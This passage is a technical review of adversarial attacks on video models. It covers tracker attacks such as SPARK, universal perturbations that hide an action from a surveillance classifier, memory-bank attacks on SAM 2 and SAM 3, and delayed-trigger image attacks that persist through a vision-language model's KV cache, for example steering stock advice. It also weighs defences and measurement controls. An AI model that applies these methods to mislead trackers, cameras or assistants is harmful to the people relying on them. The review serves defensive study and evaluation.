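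These figures are probably mixed up, because another table in the same paper lists 78.9% and 1.04 for the untargeted version of SPARK and 74.6% and 1.36 for the targeted one. The targeted results still beat the separate attacks, especially when those get as few steps as SPARK. The best of them then succeeded in only 41.8% of frames. SPARK's advantage was much smaller against a version of the tracker built on ResNet-50, a larger image network, where it reached 23.8% and the best separate attack reached 18.8% with a perturbation of about the same size.

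### Saved computation and knowledge of the future

Reusing a perturbation spreads the search for a good one over many frames, but it gives the attacker no information about later frames. SPARK already has the present frame, and given enough time, an attacker could search for an equally good perturbation from scratch. By the end of a 30-frame cycle, the perturbation has gone through 68 gradient steps, though on slightly different pictures. Running 68 steps separately on each frame would be a better test of whether SPARK gains anything besides time, since ten steps may be too few. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, by contrast, no amount of computation helps an attacker who hasn't read $x_1$.

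*Inter-frame Accelerate Attack against Video Interpolation Models* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a clearer case of saved computation. It attacks models that make a video smoother by generating a new frame between two existing ones. The attack starts each pair of frames with the perturbation from the previous pair, and does about as much damage with half the gradient steps. The attacker already had every pair of frames, so reusing perturbations could only save time.

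A good starting point can also be computed in advance, without earlier frames. In *ROOM*, Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues (2022) did this for still images. They computed perturbations that made images of one class look like another to a classifier, and picked the one most similar to all the others. Starting from this perturbation, PGD reached the same success rate up to 12 times faster.

The past supplies information about the model's state that the present frame lacks. SPARK, for example, uses the tracker's last predicted position. When Guo and colleagues withheld that position and the attacker had to rely on a separate copy of the tracker, targeted success fell from 74.6% to 46.2%.

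Knowing the model's state also matters for newer trackers that pass a vector for each object from frame to frame. Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that perturbs a frame to make these vectors differ as much as possible from the previous frame's. On a tracker called Samba, the attack lowered a combined score for object detection and identity tracking from 62.9 to 48.0 out of 100. Without the loss term that compares the two sets of vectors, the score fell only to 61.6.

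This attack uses only current and past frames, but it is far too slow for live video. Its 50 gradient steps took about 3 seconds per frame on an RTX 3090 graphics card, roughly 90 times the interval between frames at 30 frames per second. Even SPARK, at 62 milliseconds per frame in 2019, could handle only about 16 frames per second. Faster hardware helps, but trackers are also getting larger. The driving simulator attack by Wu and colleagues takes only one step per frame, which avoids most of this computation.

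Another solution is to train a generator in advance, as in *CAVALRY-V*. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, a 2026 paper on trackers for drones, prefers this approach because gradient steps during the attack are slow and could expose the attacker in high-speed tracking. The paper also mentions an attack that avoids the problem by perturbing only the picture of the target from the first frame.

### Choosing when to attack

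An attacker who wants to avoid detection may perturb only a few frames and has to decide whether to perturb each frame before seeing later ones. Mladenovic and colleagues compared this to the secretary problem. They studied an attacker who has k attempts in a stream of n inputs and estimates how much damage an attack on each input would do.

Under their rule, the attacker first watches part of the stream without attacking and records the k highest values. The attacker then attacks any input whose value is at least as high as the lowest on the list, updating the list each time. For example, an attacker with two attempts might watch four inputs with values 3, 7, 5 and 2, and record 7 and 5. If the next inputs have values 4, 6, 9, 1, 8 and 5, the attacker skips 4 and attacks 6 and 9. The total is 15, while the best possible choice, 9 and 8, would have given 17.

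Mladenovic and colleagues proved that, for long streams in random order, the rule achieves on average at least 42.7% of the best possible total with two attempts and 47.7% with four. It came much closer to the best possible total in tests on ImageNet photographs. With 1,000 attempts and a one-step gradient attack, it succeeded 95.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for choosing after seeing the whole stream and 65.0% for choosing at random.

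An attacker without access to the target model has to estimate the values on another model. If an input that is truly among the k best has at least probability γ of also ranking among the k best by the estimates, the guarantee is at worst multiplied by γ. With γ = 0.8, the 42.7% becomes 34.2%. Poor estimates can make the rule worse than random choice. In a test on handwritten digits with PGD, the rule succeeded 49.7% of the time and random choice 67.9%. The reported explanation is that many perturbations that seemed very strong on the attacker's model failed on the target.

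Two of the rule's assumptions fit video poorly. Vulnerable moments in a video probably come in runs, not in the random order the rule assumes. A run could pass while the attacker is still watching, or the attacker could use up every attempt on a single run. The rule also adds up the values of separate attacks as if they didn't affect each other. If a tracker has already lost its target, a second attack may achieve nothing.

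In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) used the model's confidence to choose when to attack. Their target model forecasts electricity use in homes one minute ahead and gives each forecast as a range. The attacker records the widths of recent ranges and attacks when the current range is among the widest 10%. Because the record is continually updated, the threshold adapts when conditions change.

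The paper describes wide ranges as a sign of high confidence, but a wide range normally means the model is unsure, and the paper also reports that the ranges widen in volatile periods. The attack therefore occurs when the model is least certain, often at peaks in demand.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report errors up to 2.42 times as large as those from an attack that ignores confidence, with perturbations at fewer than 10% of time steps. But they measured the error only at the attacked moments, and an unsure model makes larger errors even without an attack. In one of their tests, tripling the size of the perturbation raised the error at the chosen moments only from 0.280 to 0.310, while the error from the attack that ignores confidence rose from 0.129 to 0.287. Much of the error at the chosen moments may therefore have been there already. Comparing the errors at the same moments with and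 without the attack would show how much the attack added.

A video version could monitor the confidence of a tracker or classifier in the same way. It would need the same control, because a tracker is also more likely to fail without an attack when its confidence is low, for instance while another object hides the target.

### Perturbations that don't depend on the past

Universal perturbations need no information about the stream but, like the flicker by Pony and colleagues, they must work wherever the model's clips begin. Li, Song and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* with C3D, a convolutional classifier that takes 16 frames at a time. As its window slides along the stream, the same frame may be fifth in one clip and ninth in another.

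The perturbation computed for a frame depends heavily on the frame's position in the clip. Li and colleagues computed perturbations for the same frames at each of the 16 positions and measured how similar they were, where 1 means identical. Moving a frame by one position lowered the similarity to between 0.32 and 0.47, and some larger shifts lowered it below 0.2. A perturbation made for one clip boundary therefore loses much of its effect if the model uses another.

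Their solution is a circular universal perturbation, a set of 16 patterns that the attacker computes in advance and plays in a loop. Whatever the boundary, the model receives all 16 patterns in the same cyclic order, but may start with any of them. The training therefore rotates the set by every possible offset o and looks for patterns p that work in all of these positions:

$$\min_p\ \sum_{o}\Big[\lambda\sum_{x\in \mathcal T}-\log\big(1-Q(x+\text{Roll}(p,o))\big)+\sum_{x\in \mathcal S}-\log Q(x+\text{Roll}(p,o))\Big]$$

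Here Roll(p, o) is the rotated set and Q is the score the classifier gives the correct label. $\mathcal T$ contains clips of the action the attacker wants to hide, and $\mathcal S$ contains clips of all other actions. The part with $\mathcal T$ lowers Q for the hidden action, and the part with $\mathcal S$ keeps Q high for the others.

Someone who wants a shop camera to miss a theft doesn't know in advance when it will happen, and making the classifier mislabel every customer would raise suspicion. If the perturbation mainly affects one action, the attacker can leave it running all day. One such perturbation, which changed each colour value by at most 10 steps out of 255, made C3D misclassify more than 80% of clips of the chosen action, while most other actions kept their correct labels. A simpler version that repeated one pattern on every frame worked on only some videos.

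Li and colleagues chose this method partly because it needs no computation during the attack, so delay doesn't matter. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, it corresponds to always adding 0.5, which worked only half the time. Real classifiers are often easier to fool because one pattern can mislead them on most clips of an action, whereas the two inputs in the example need opposite changes.

Universal perturbations work against current models as well as old ones such as C3D. For example, Tang and colleagues used a universal patch to make video language models write overly long answers.

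A universal perturbation is the natural baseline for attacks that use past frames, since it takes less computation and adds no delay. In the speech tests by Xie and colleagues, an attack that used the sound so far raised the error rate by only 2 to 3 percentage points more than universal noise did. SPARK's comparisons on trackers omit this baseline. Guo and colleagues expected universal perturbations to fail often because each video has a different target, but later results, such as the pattern that Shen and colleagues trained on SAM 3, show that they can work well against trackers.

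## Attacks on what a model remembers

A model's memory can make a change in one frame affect the frames after it. The simplest case is a running average. Suppose a model gives each frame a score s between 0 and 1 and updates its state h by

$$h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + 0.2\,s_t$$

Clean frames score 1, attacked frames score 0, and the model makes an error whenever h is below 0.5. If h starts at 1 and the attacker perturbs ten frames in a row, the state changes as follows:

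| Frame | Score | h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third attacked frame | 0 | 0.512 | correct |
| Fourth attacked frame | 0 | 0.410 | wrong |
| Tenth attacked frame | 0 | 0.107 | wrong |
| First clean frame afterwards | 1 | 0.286 | wrong |
| Second clean frame | 1 | 0.429 | wrong |
| Third clean frame | 1 | 0.543 | correct |

Averaging delays both the error and the recovery. An attack on three frames or fewer causes no errors, but after ten attacked frames the model still gets the next two clean frames wrong. The recovery delay is limited because h can't fall below 0. Starting from 0, successive clean frames raise h to 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and 0.59, so the model gets at most three clean frames wrong after an attack of any length.

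A tracker may recover much more slowly, because its memory affects what it finds in a new frame. In the example, suppose a clean frame scores 1 if h was at least 0.5 beforehand and 0 otherwise, because a model with a corrupted memory no longer recognises the target. Four attacked frames then bring h down to 0.41, so every later frame scores 0 and the model never recovers. Real trackers fall somewhere between these two cases.

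### Corrupting a tracker's memory bank

In SAM 2 and SAM 3, the first frame's entry in the memory bank, $E_1$, serves as a permanent anchor. A memory encoder computes it from the frame's features and the mask that the model predicts from the user's prompt, which can be a mask, a point, a box or, for SAM 3, a phrase. For each later frame, the model compares the frame's features $F_i$ with the stored features B and adds a weighted mix of them:

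$$A_i = \operatorname{softmax}(F_i B^\top)B + F_i$$

Normally, $A_i$ peaks strongly where the target is, and the model uses it to predict the new mask. A corrupted anchor can therefore directly affect every later frame. A wrong mask also enters the bank and influences the next prediction, creating feedback like that in the second example.

In October 2025, *Vanish into Thin Air* introduced UAP-SAM2, a universal attack on SAM 2. Noise in one randomly chosen frame in the middle of a video did little damage, presumably because the anchor and the other stored frames were still clean. UAP-SAM2 therefore adds the same pattern to every frame. The pattern is trained to make the target look like background, move each frame's features away from their clean values, and make the features of consecutive frames differ.

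On a small version of SAM 2 with point prompts, a pattern with a budget of 10/255 lowered the average overlap between predicted and true masks to between 34% and 42% on three video datasets. SAM 2 averages more than 76% on clean data.

Only the third aim concerns links between frames, and it affects the memory indirectly. Its loss uses features from the image encoder, which processes each frame separately before the model uses the memory bank. The paper reports that the attack was consistently stronger on video than on still images, and cites this as evidence that the attack disrupts the links. But most of the differences were small, and for one version of the model with point prompts the attack was weaker on video, where the overlap was 49.0%, compared with 39.2% on images.

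### Why an empty mask is not enough

Many attacks on these models try to make the predicted mask empty. Shen and colleagues (2026) point out that the target can remain in memory even when such an attack succeeds. The model gives every pixel a number and counts the pixel as part of the target if the number is above zero, but the memory encoder uses the numbers themselves instead of the finished mask.

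For example, suppose an attack lowers the scores of the target's pixels from +6 to −1, while the background stays at −8. No score is above zero, so the mask is empty. But the target's scores are still 7 higher than the background's, and the model stores this difference in memory, so it may find the target again in a later frame.

The first-frame experiments by Gebremedhin and colleagues support this explanation. An attack that only suppressed the mask lowered SAM 2's tracking quality from 0.836 to 0.497. They then added two losses that use distractors, which are other regions the model might mistake for the target. The first loss moves the predicted mask towards the distractors, and the second makes the target's features resemble those of the distractors. Adding only the first lowered quality to 0.202, adding only the second lowered it to 0.291, and adding both lowered it to 0.076.

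AUV, the attack that Shen and colleagues published in November 2026, doesn't use the predicted mask as a training target at all. Its loss for the first frame compares stored features:

$$L_{\text{init}}=\frac{\|\tilde E_1-E_1^{\emptyset}\|_2^2}{n}+\exp\Big(-\frac{10\,\|\tilde E_1-E_1\|_2^2}{n}\Big)$$

Here $\tilde E_1$ is the memory of the attacked frame, $E_1$ is the memory of the clean frame, and n is the number of values in each. $E_1^{\emptyset}$ is what the model would store for the clean frame if the mask were zero everywhere. Minimising the first part makes the attacked frame's memory resemble the memory of a frame in which nobody has marked a target.

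The second part pushes the attacked memory away from the clean one. It equals 1 when the two are identical and shrinks quickly as they move apart. It falls to 0.37 at a mean squared difference of 0.1 and to below 0.01 at 0.5, so it has almost no influence beyond that point.

For each later frame i, AUV minimises how much the attacked features $\tilde A_i$ vary across the picture:

$$L_{\text{prop}}^{(i)}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u}\big\|\tilde A_i(u)-\tilde\mu_i\big\|_2^2$$

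where u runs over all positions and $\tilde\mu_i$ is the average over them. If four positions have the values 0, 0, 0 and 4, their average is 1 and the loss is 3. If all four have the value 1, the average is the same but the loss is 0, and nothing remains to show where the target is.

Training starts with the first frame alone, because otherwise the second loss would have to work against an anchor that still contains a clear picture of the target. Training then continues on eight-frame sequences with both losses and produces a single pattern for all videos.

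With masks as prompts, the AUV attack lowered SAM 3's J&F score (the average of mask overlap and contour accuracy) on DAVIS 2017 from 92.2 to 8.4. The best earlier attack, UAP-SAM2, lowered it only to 55.4, even after Shen and colleagues retrained it on SAM 3 with the same budget and training videos as AUV.

### How much of the damage passes through memory

AUV adds the same pattern to every frame, whatever came before, so it is the model that links the frames and not the attacker. This also means that every frame carries its own noise, and the score of 8.4 alone doesn't show how much of the damage passes through memory. Shen and colleagues separated the two by perturbing only some of the frames. The table gives J&F scores on DAVIS 2017:

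| Frames used in training | Only first frame perturbed | Only later frames perturbed | All frames perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First frame | 47.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Later frames | 70.1 | 13.6 | 28.9 |
| Both | 23.3 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

When an attack perturbs only the first frame, any error in the later, clean frames must come from the model's memory. The full attack still lowered the score from 92.2 to 23.3 here. The same perturbation works on many videos, so the attacker doesn't need to see the first frame in advance.

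The middle column shows that the attack also works without a corrupted anchor. With a clean first frame and noise in all the others, the score was 9.6. For the pattern trained only on later frames, perturbing the first frame as well made the attack much weaker, raising the score from 13.6 to 28.9, probably because the stored and new features then contained the same noise and matched better.

Shen and colleagues conclude that a pattern trained on one stage doesn't work well on the other. This holds for the pattern trained on later frames, which left a score of 70.1 when applied to the first frame alone. But the pattern trained on the first frame did more damage in later frames than in the first. On MOSEv1, a dataset with more crowded scenes, training on both stages gave almost the same result as training on the first frame alone (21.1 and 21.4 when all frames were perturbed).

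AUV also works on still images, where there is no video memory to corrupt. On ADE20K images with box prompts, it lowered SAM 3's mask overlap from 81.4% to 15.8%, while UAP-SAM2 lowered it only to 61.9%. Part of AUV's advantage on video therefore comes from a pattern that hides objects better in individual images.

Attacking the stored features also helps the attacker because these features hardly depend on whether the user marks the target with masks, points or boxes. Their similarity across the three was between 0.98 and 1.00, while the features the model uses to predict the mask had similarities as low as 0.61. A pattern trained only with user-provided masks lowered the DAVIS score to 7.1 for points and 7.6 for boxes.

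The attack needs the model's weights during training, and it weakens at small budgets. With mask prompts on DAVIS, the score was 18.1 at a budget of 6/255 but 55.6 at 4/255. But on MOSEv2, a harder successor to MOSEv1, the score was lower at 4/255 (21.0) than at 10/255 (24.6). A larger budget allows every pattern that a smaller one does, so the training evidently doesn't always find the best pattern.

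Discarding memories didn't help much. On one version of SAM 2, randomly dropping three quarters of the stored frames other than the anchor raised the score under attack from 12.1 to only 18.2. Three trackers with more selective memory scored between 15.8 and 20.7. Every new frame contains the noise, so the memory soon fills with corrupted features again.

Even when only the first frame is perturbed, recovery is difficult. Gebremedhin and colleagues gave less weight to stored frames on which SAM 2 had low confidence, which raised tracking quality from 0.076 to 0.101. Training part of the model on perturbed videos instead raised it to 0.129, and combining the two defences raised it to 0.133. They recomputed the attack against each defence, which makes the test fair. But their videos were only 100 frames long, or 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second, so they didn't test whether a tracker would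 recover over several minutes.

### Perturbations that fade in generated video

In *Immune2V*, Long, Kara and colleagues (2026) found that perturbations fade quickly in models that turn a single picture into a video. They wanted people to be able to protect a photograph by adding faint noise before posting it, so that any deepfake video made from it would be badly distorted. But noise designed for still-image generators mainly affected the beginning of the video, and later frames returned to normal.

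They identified two causes in Wan 2.1, a large open model that generates a video from a picture and a text prompt. The model's video encoder receives the picture followed by blank frames and converts them into a series of segments. Each segment depends only on its own frames and earlier ones, and the first frame's influence fades along the series. The noise therefore changes the first segment strongly and the later ones hardly at all. The gradients from the later segments are also close to zero, so ordinary optimisation concentrates on the first.

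The text prompt is the other cause. The model starts from random noise and refines it into a video over many steps, using the prompt at every step. A prompt that suits the picture makes the result more like a normal video, even if the attack has corrupted the encoded picture.

Immune2V has a loss for each cause. For the encoder, it chooses a target video in which a different picture fills every frame, and minimises

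$$L_{\text{ST}}=\sum_{t}\big\|z_t^{\text{adv}}-z_t^{\text{tgt}}\big\|_2$$

where $z_t^{\text{adv}}$ is segment t of the attacked video and $z_t^{\text{tgt}}$ the same segment of the target. Since no frame of the target is blank, every segment has something definite to move towards. The other loss makes the perturbed picture affect the model in the same way as an unsuitable prompt would, such as one about fireworks for a picture of a swan.

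The table compares the result with PhotoGuard-E, an image defence that Long and colleagues adapted to attack the video encoder. They used 50 pictures, and lower numbers mean more damage:

| Measure | Clean picture | PhotoGuard-E | Immune2V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original picture | 84.97 | 73.36 | 73.58 |
| Consistency of the subject | 95.88 | 93.63 | 91.71 |
| Smoothness of motion | 96.26 | 95.44 | 93.42 |
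| Visual quality | 5.24 | 4.78 | 4.35 |

Immune2V improves modestly on PhotoGuard-E. In comparisons of paired videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the motion worse with Immune2V in 70.0% of cases, but the consistency of the subject worse in only 56.7%. All these measures cover the video as a whole, so they don't show how quickly the damage fades from frame to frame. The noise was also strong, with a budget of 32/255. At 8/255, the similarity to the original picture was 84.41, almost the same as with a clean picture.

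The difference from SAM 2 probably comes from how the first frame affects later ones. SAM 2 rereads its stored first frame for every new frame, whereas in Wan's encoder the picture's influence weakens as it passes through a chain of steps. The prompt also keeps adding correct information, much as clean scores do in the running average.

### Persistence through the KV cache

Perturbations don't automatically persist in language models either. The October 2026 paper *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* studied perturbed images that leave a conversation normal until the user asks a certain question, which the model answers as the attacker wants. For example, when a user asks which stock to buy, the model recommends GameStop. The researchers tested an ordinary attack of this kind, optimised with the image always available to the model. It never succeeded when they masked the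 image before the final question so that later tokens couldn't use it.

The persistent version computes the loss on the final answer with the image already masked, so the optimised noise can affect that answer only through the cache of later tokens. With a noise budget of 8/255 on Qwen3-VL-8B, the attack succeeded about 80–90% of the time on photographs of landmarks and 40–60% on everyday photographs. The landmark photographs came with questions about stocks and political parties, and the everyday ones with questions about cars and phones, so the difference may be due to the questions as much as the photographs.

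The image could also have worked through the text, by changing the wording of the model's earlier replies. To test this, the researchers recorded a conversation with the perturbed image and ran exactly the same words again with the clean image. This gave two caches for one text. They did the same with a conversation recorded with the clean image, and then asked the final question with each combination. The table gives success as a share of the cases in which the original attack worked:

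| Conversation recorded with | Cache computed with | Attack trained with image masked at the final question | Attack trained with image masked after the first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed image | Perturbed image | 100% | 100% |
| Perturbed image | Clean image | 0% | 0% |
| Clean image | Perturbed image | 57% | 92% |
| Clean image | Clean image | 0% | 0% |

The attack's effect comes from the perturbed cache rather than the text of the conversation. The attack never worked without that cache, and the cache often worked when paired with a conversation that the attack hadn't influenced.

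The effect weakens as the conversation gets longer, but training the attack on longer conversations helps it last. After 100 turns, an attack trained on up to 6 turns still worked for 50% of the images, and one trained on up to 12 turns worked for 85%. These figures count the best of three attempts per image. Averaged over all attempts, the success rates were 23% and 42%.

Limiting how far back a model's layers can attend doesn't prevent an attack's effect from persisting. In Gemma-4-12B, 40 of the 48 layers use only the latest 1,024 tokens, but the attack still succeeded 73% of the time after six turns. The other eight layers can attend further back, and tokens can pass the effect from one window to the next.

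Replacing the conversation with a summary didn't remove the effect either if the model kept the cache it had computed while writing the summary. The attack then succeeded 89% of the time on average if the image was available until the model had written the summary, and 70% if only in the first turn. In the cache-swap test, recomputing the cache without the perturbed image removed the effect completely. Recomputing takes time and memory, and saving these is the main reason to keep a cache.

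All these tests used still images in text conversations, and the attacker had the model's weights. In a video stream, most later tokens come from new frames instead of text. The experiments don't show whether those tokens would preserve the effect equally well.

### Crowding out earlier footage

An attacker can also make a model lose information it needs by pushing earlier tokens out of a limited cache. *KeyMem* (Song et al., November 2026) tested a defence against this, using as its main example the 20 seconds of captions that had filled most of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's memory.

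Their defence limits how much of the memory any period can occupy. KeyMem divides the stream into periods of 10 seconds, and in the main tests each period can keep at most 96 of the 512 tokens. A segment of L seconds overlaps at most ⌈L/10⌉ + 1 periods, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so it can never hold more than

$$\big(\lceil L/10\rceil+1\big)\times 96$$

tokens. For a 20-second segment this is 288 tokens, or 56% of the memory. If the segment starts exactly at the beginning of a period, it overlaps only two periods and can hold at most 37.5%. The limit holds whatever the segment shows. In the caption example, KeyMem reduced the segment's share from 84% to 34%, and accuracy rose from 58.3% to 85.0%.

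However, limiting the captions doesn't guarantee that the model keeps the right earlier tokens. Song and colleagues compared the cap with a simpler rule, called equal spans, which divides the time so far into eight parts and gives each an equal share of the memory. They placed the captions directly after the first clip and averaged the results over three ways of scoring tokens:

| Rule | Largest share held by captions | Accuracy on the earlier clip |
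|---|---|---|
| Equal spans | 68.5% | 91.1% |
| Cap alone | 37.5% | 86.7% |
| Cap with random selection (KeyMem) | 37.5% | 82.2% |

Equal spans let the captions take up almost twice as much memory but preserved the earlier clip better. The cap also applies to useful footage, so the ten seconds of the first clip could keep no more than 96 tokens.

KeyMem's random selection is meant to defend against attackers who know the selection rule and can simulate it. A secret key determines the random choices, so these attackers can't predict exactly which tokens the model will keep. To test this, Song and colleagues let a simulated attacker choose among 16 ordinary video segments and two start times, but not alter any pixels.

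When the attacker tried only to push out earlier tokens, accuracy on the earlier clips fell by 16.6 percentage points with one unprotected scoring rule and by at most 5.5 points with any of the time-based limits. When the attacker instead chose segments that led to wrong answers, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 64.4% even for a model that kept every token. Much of that damage therefore came from footage that directly caused errors, which rules about memory cannot prevent.

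Against the attacker who aimed for wrong answers, KeyMem kept 4.4 to 9.5 percentage points more accuracy when its key was secret than when the attacker knew it. The equal-spans method, which needs no key, sometimes did much better than KeyMem with a secret key. With attention-based scores, it kept 75.6% accuracy on the earlier clips, compared with 56.2% for KeyMem. Song and colleagues therefore treat dividing memory over time as the main protection and the key as an optional addition.

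Random selection also lowers accuracy on older clips in long streams, because a token has to survive a new draw every few seconds. A token with a 90% chance of surviving each draw would have only a 7% chance of surviving 25. In 200-second streams with captions and attention-based scores, KeyMem's accuracy on questions about clips more than 100 seconds old was 35.8%, where guessing would give 20%. Accuracy was 63.3% with equal spans and 55.0% with a version of KeyMem that makes a single random draw for each token and keeps it throughout.

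The main tests were fairly artificial. Song and colleagues joined short clips of human actions into 30 streams and asked one multiple-choice question per clip. They tested the deliberate attacker on only one model. The cap also doesn't help against long segments. For 60 seconds of captions, the formula allows 672 tokens, which is more than the whole memory holds. Captions throughout the stream defeated every time-based rule.

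Because the cap doesn't depend on content, it would still hold if an attacker added adversarial noise to make frames score higher. But it limits only the number of tokens, and a few perturbed tokens might be enough to mislead the model. The KV cache experiments suggest that discarding those tokens later might not help.

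## How attacks across frames are measured

Two attacks can both report a success rate of 75% and still be impossible to compare. To interpret such a figure, one needs to know what the attacker sees and when, which frames the attacker can change, the budget over the whole sequence, any delay before a perturbation takes effect, and what counts as a success. These conditions vary widely among the attacks in earlier sections:

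| Attack | What the attacker sees of the test video | Frames changed | Limit on the change | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK, targeted | Present and past frames, tracker's last position | All after the first | Penalty on size | Tracker within 20 pixels of the attacker's chosen position, frame by frame |
| Universal flicker | Nothing | All | Up to 20% of the colour range | Wrong label for the clip |
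| AUV | Nothing | All | 10/255 per frame | Low overlap and contour score |
| CAVALRY-V | Each frame separately | All | 16/255 per frame | Lower marks for written answers |
| Attack on driving models by Bin Jahlan and colleagues | Whole video | 60 selected frames | 32/255, then 16/255 | Word overlap below 0.5 |

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on what counts as a success. Suppose an attacker pulls a tracker off its target for 30 frames in each of ten 100-frame videos. The success rate is 30% if each frame is counted separately, 100% if one wrong frame is enough for a video to count, and 0% if the whole trajectory has to be wrong. Guo and colleagues define a successful untargeted attack on a tracker as one where the predicted box misses the target completely in every frame. In their results, however, they count individual frames and measure the distance between centres instead of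 overlap.

Budgets can also be unclear. The attack by Bin Jahlan and colleagues has two stages, with limits of 32/255 and 16/255. The published formula doesn't make clear whether the second limit applies to the change from the first stage's output. If it does, a colour value could move by up to 48/255 in total.

An attack's delay is easy to overlook in tests on recorded video because the computer can pause the video while the attack runs. SPARK was too slow for live video at 30 frames per second, but the tracker in the experiment still received every frame with its own finished perturbation.

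### Controls for information across frames

An attack may work well on video without gaining anything from the links between frames. Four comparisons help to tell, and invented numbers show how to read them:

| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One static pattern on every frame | 40% |
| Separate attack on each frame | 55% |
| History-dependent attack, given the history of another video | 57% |
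| History-dependent attack, given the real history | 65% |
| Whole-clip attack | 80% |

If all five attacks have the same budget and computing time, the 15 points between the first two rows measure the gain from fitting the perturbation to each frame. The next 2 points come from the method, such as a better starting point. The 8 points after that come from information in the real history. The attacker loses the last 15 points by not seeing later frames.

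Replacing the history with another video's is usually a better control than deleting it. An attack network trained with a history may fail without one simply because it has never received such an input.

Guo and colleagues ran the separate attack with the same number of gradient rounds as SPARK. SPARK was far better at making the tracker follow a chosen path. When any wrong position was enough, SPARK lowered the tracker's precision by 78.9 percentage points and the best separate attack by 72.1, though SPARK used noise about half as large. Reusing earlier perturbations therefore seems to help more with steering a tracker than with making it miss its target.

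Another of their comparisons is less fair. They adapted the sparse attack by Wei and colleagues to use the previous 30 frames, and it reached the chosen path in only 16.0% of frames. But its average perturbation was 0.27 colour steps, a fifth of SPARK's 1.36, so its lower success rate may be due more to the smaller noise than to how it uses earlier frames.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a perturbation still works if the attacker holds it for several frames. Computing a new one every tenth frame succeeded 53.7% of the time, while computing new ones at random, for 10% of frames on average, succeeded 17.8% of the time. They conclude that perturbations carry over to nearby frames. However, the first version used 4.6 gradient rounds per frame and the second only 0.95. Ten rounds on every tenth frame should average one per frame, so either the 4.6 is wrong or the first version used far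 more computation than the description implies.

The easiest control, and sometimes the most revealing, is a static pattern, which is the same on every frame. Li and colleagues designed a loop of 16 patterns to attack the C3D classifier and also tested a static one. On UCF101, the static pattern made the classifier miss the chosen actions in 87.58% of cases, and the loop did so in 87.52%. Varying the pattern over time added nothing on UCF101, perhaps because many of its actions are recognisable from a single frame, but it helped on other videos.

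*CAVALRY-V* also reports results for an existing static pattern from an earlier attack, X-Transfer. Averaged over the seven target models, the static pattern lowered the benchmark score by 0.13, about four fifths of the 0.16 drop caused by CAVALRY-V.

CAVALRY-V's generator also processes each frame separately, so any information across frames must have come from its training batches. Removing the later training stages weakened the attack in an ablation, but those stages also added a large set of questions about still images. Training on the same frames, with no two from the same video in a batch, would isolate the effect of information across frames.

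Guo and colleagues tested the effect of history by varying how many earlier increments SPARK could use, from 5 to 30. Both the success rate and the size of the perturbation rose with that number, so this test didn't measure the effect of history at a fixed perturbation budget.

Pony and colleagues instead shuffled the perturbation, a universal flicker. They also tested random flickers, including one that jumped between the lowest and highest values. Against I3D, this last flicker succeeded on 48.0% of videos, slightly more than the shuffled one, so it is the stricter control. Across four models, the optimised flicker beat the strongest random one by 30 to 45 percentage points. The order of the values matters, although shuffling also makes the flicker change faster. A constant colour shift of the same size would show how much the model depends on change over time.

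The whole-clip attack is an upper reference for the causal attack only if its search is good, which it was not in the speech experiments by Xie and colleagues. A simple fix is to start the whole-clip search from the causal attack's solution and keep the best result found, so that the reference is never weaker than the causal attack.

No study described so far seems to have run all four controls. These controls concern the attacker, whereas attacks on a single frame show what the model carries forward. Shen and colleagues tested the model's reliance on memory by varying how often they gave SAM 3 the true mask again, from every second frame to never. AUV did more damage than UAP-SAM2 at every setting, and its lead was largest when the model had to rely on memory alone.

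### What the common measures hide

An attack's success rate depends on which videos are counted. Pony and colleagues excluded videos that the model already misclassified, while other studies count these as successes. Reporting the drop in accuracy avoids this problem, but the model's original accuracy limits how large the drop can be. SPARK lowered a tracker's precision by 43.6 points on UAV123, a set of drone videos, and by 38.2 points on LaSOT, a set of longer videos. The tracker started at 76.9% on UAV123 and 43.5% on LaSOT, so the smaller drop on LaSOT was a larger share of its original precision (88%, compared with 57% on UAV123).

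Mean absolute perturbation adds up the size of every colour change and divides by the number of colour values in all the frames:

$$\text{MAP}=\frac{1}{TMC}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{c=1}^{C}|\delta_t(i,c)|$$

for T frames of M pixels with C colour channels. Like an average budget, it can hide a large change to a single frame. It also ignores the order of the frames, so Pony and colleagues report the mean absolute change of the perturbation from one frame to the next as well. The flicker that worked from any starting frame was larger than their ordinary universal flicker (18.0% of the colour range compared with 15.5%), but changed less between frames (14.0% compared with 15.7%).

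Query counts measure how many times a black-box attacker must query the target model, but not the work done elsewhere. *FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that made no queries and succeeded on 70% of UCF101 videos against C3D, while a comparison attack needed 3,968 queries for 72%. The no-query attack takes a feature map from a published network such as C3D or I3D. These were also the two target models, so an attack that makes no queries can still use knowledge of its target.

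The number of queries also depends on the perturbation budget. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), raising the budget from 10 to 25 cut the average from 5,287 queries to 1,765. But people correctly judged whether a picture had been altered for 47% of pictures at the lower budget and 68% at the higher one. An attack can therefore look more efficient only because it makes more visible changes.

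For trackers, overlap is the area the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area they cover together. Centre error is the distance between their midpoints. Guo and colleagues treat the target as found if the centre error is below 20 pixels. A box 100 pixels wide that is 25 pixels too far to the right counts as a failure, although its overlap is 0.6. A box 15 pixels wide that is 18 pixels off counts as correct, although it doesn't touch the target. Averaging either measure over a video also hides whether the tracker lost its target once for a long time or many times briefly.

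Written answers are the hardest outputs to score. Bin Jahlan and colleagues divide the number of words two descriptions share by the number of distinct words across the two, and count an attack as successful if the result is below 0.5. "The car stops at the light" and "The vehicle halts at the signal" share only two of eight words, which gives 0.25, so the attack would count as a success even though the meaning is the same. "The car turns left at the light" and "The car turns right at the light" share five of seven words, which gives 0.71, so a dangerous error would count as a failed attack.

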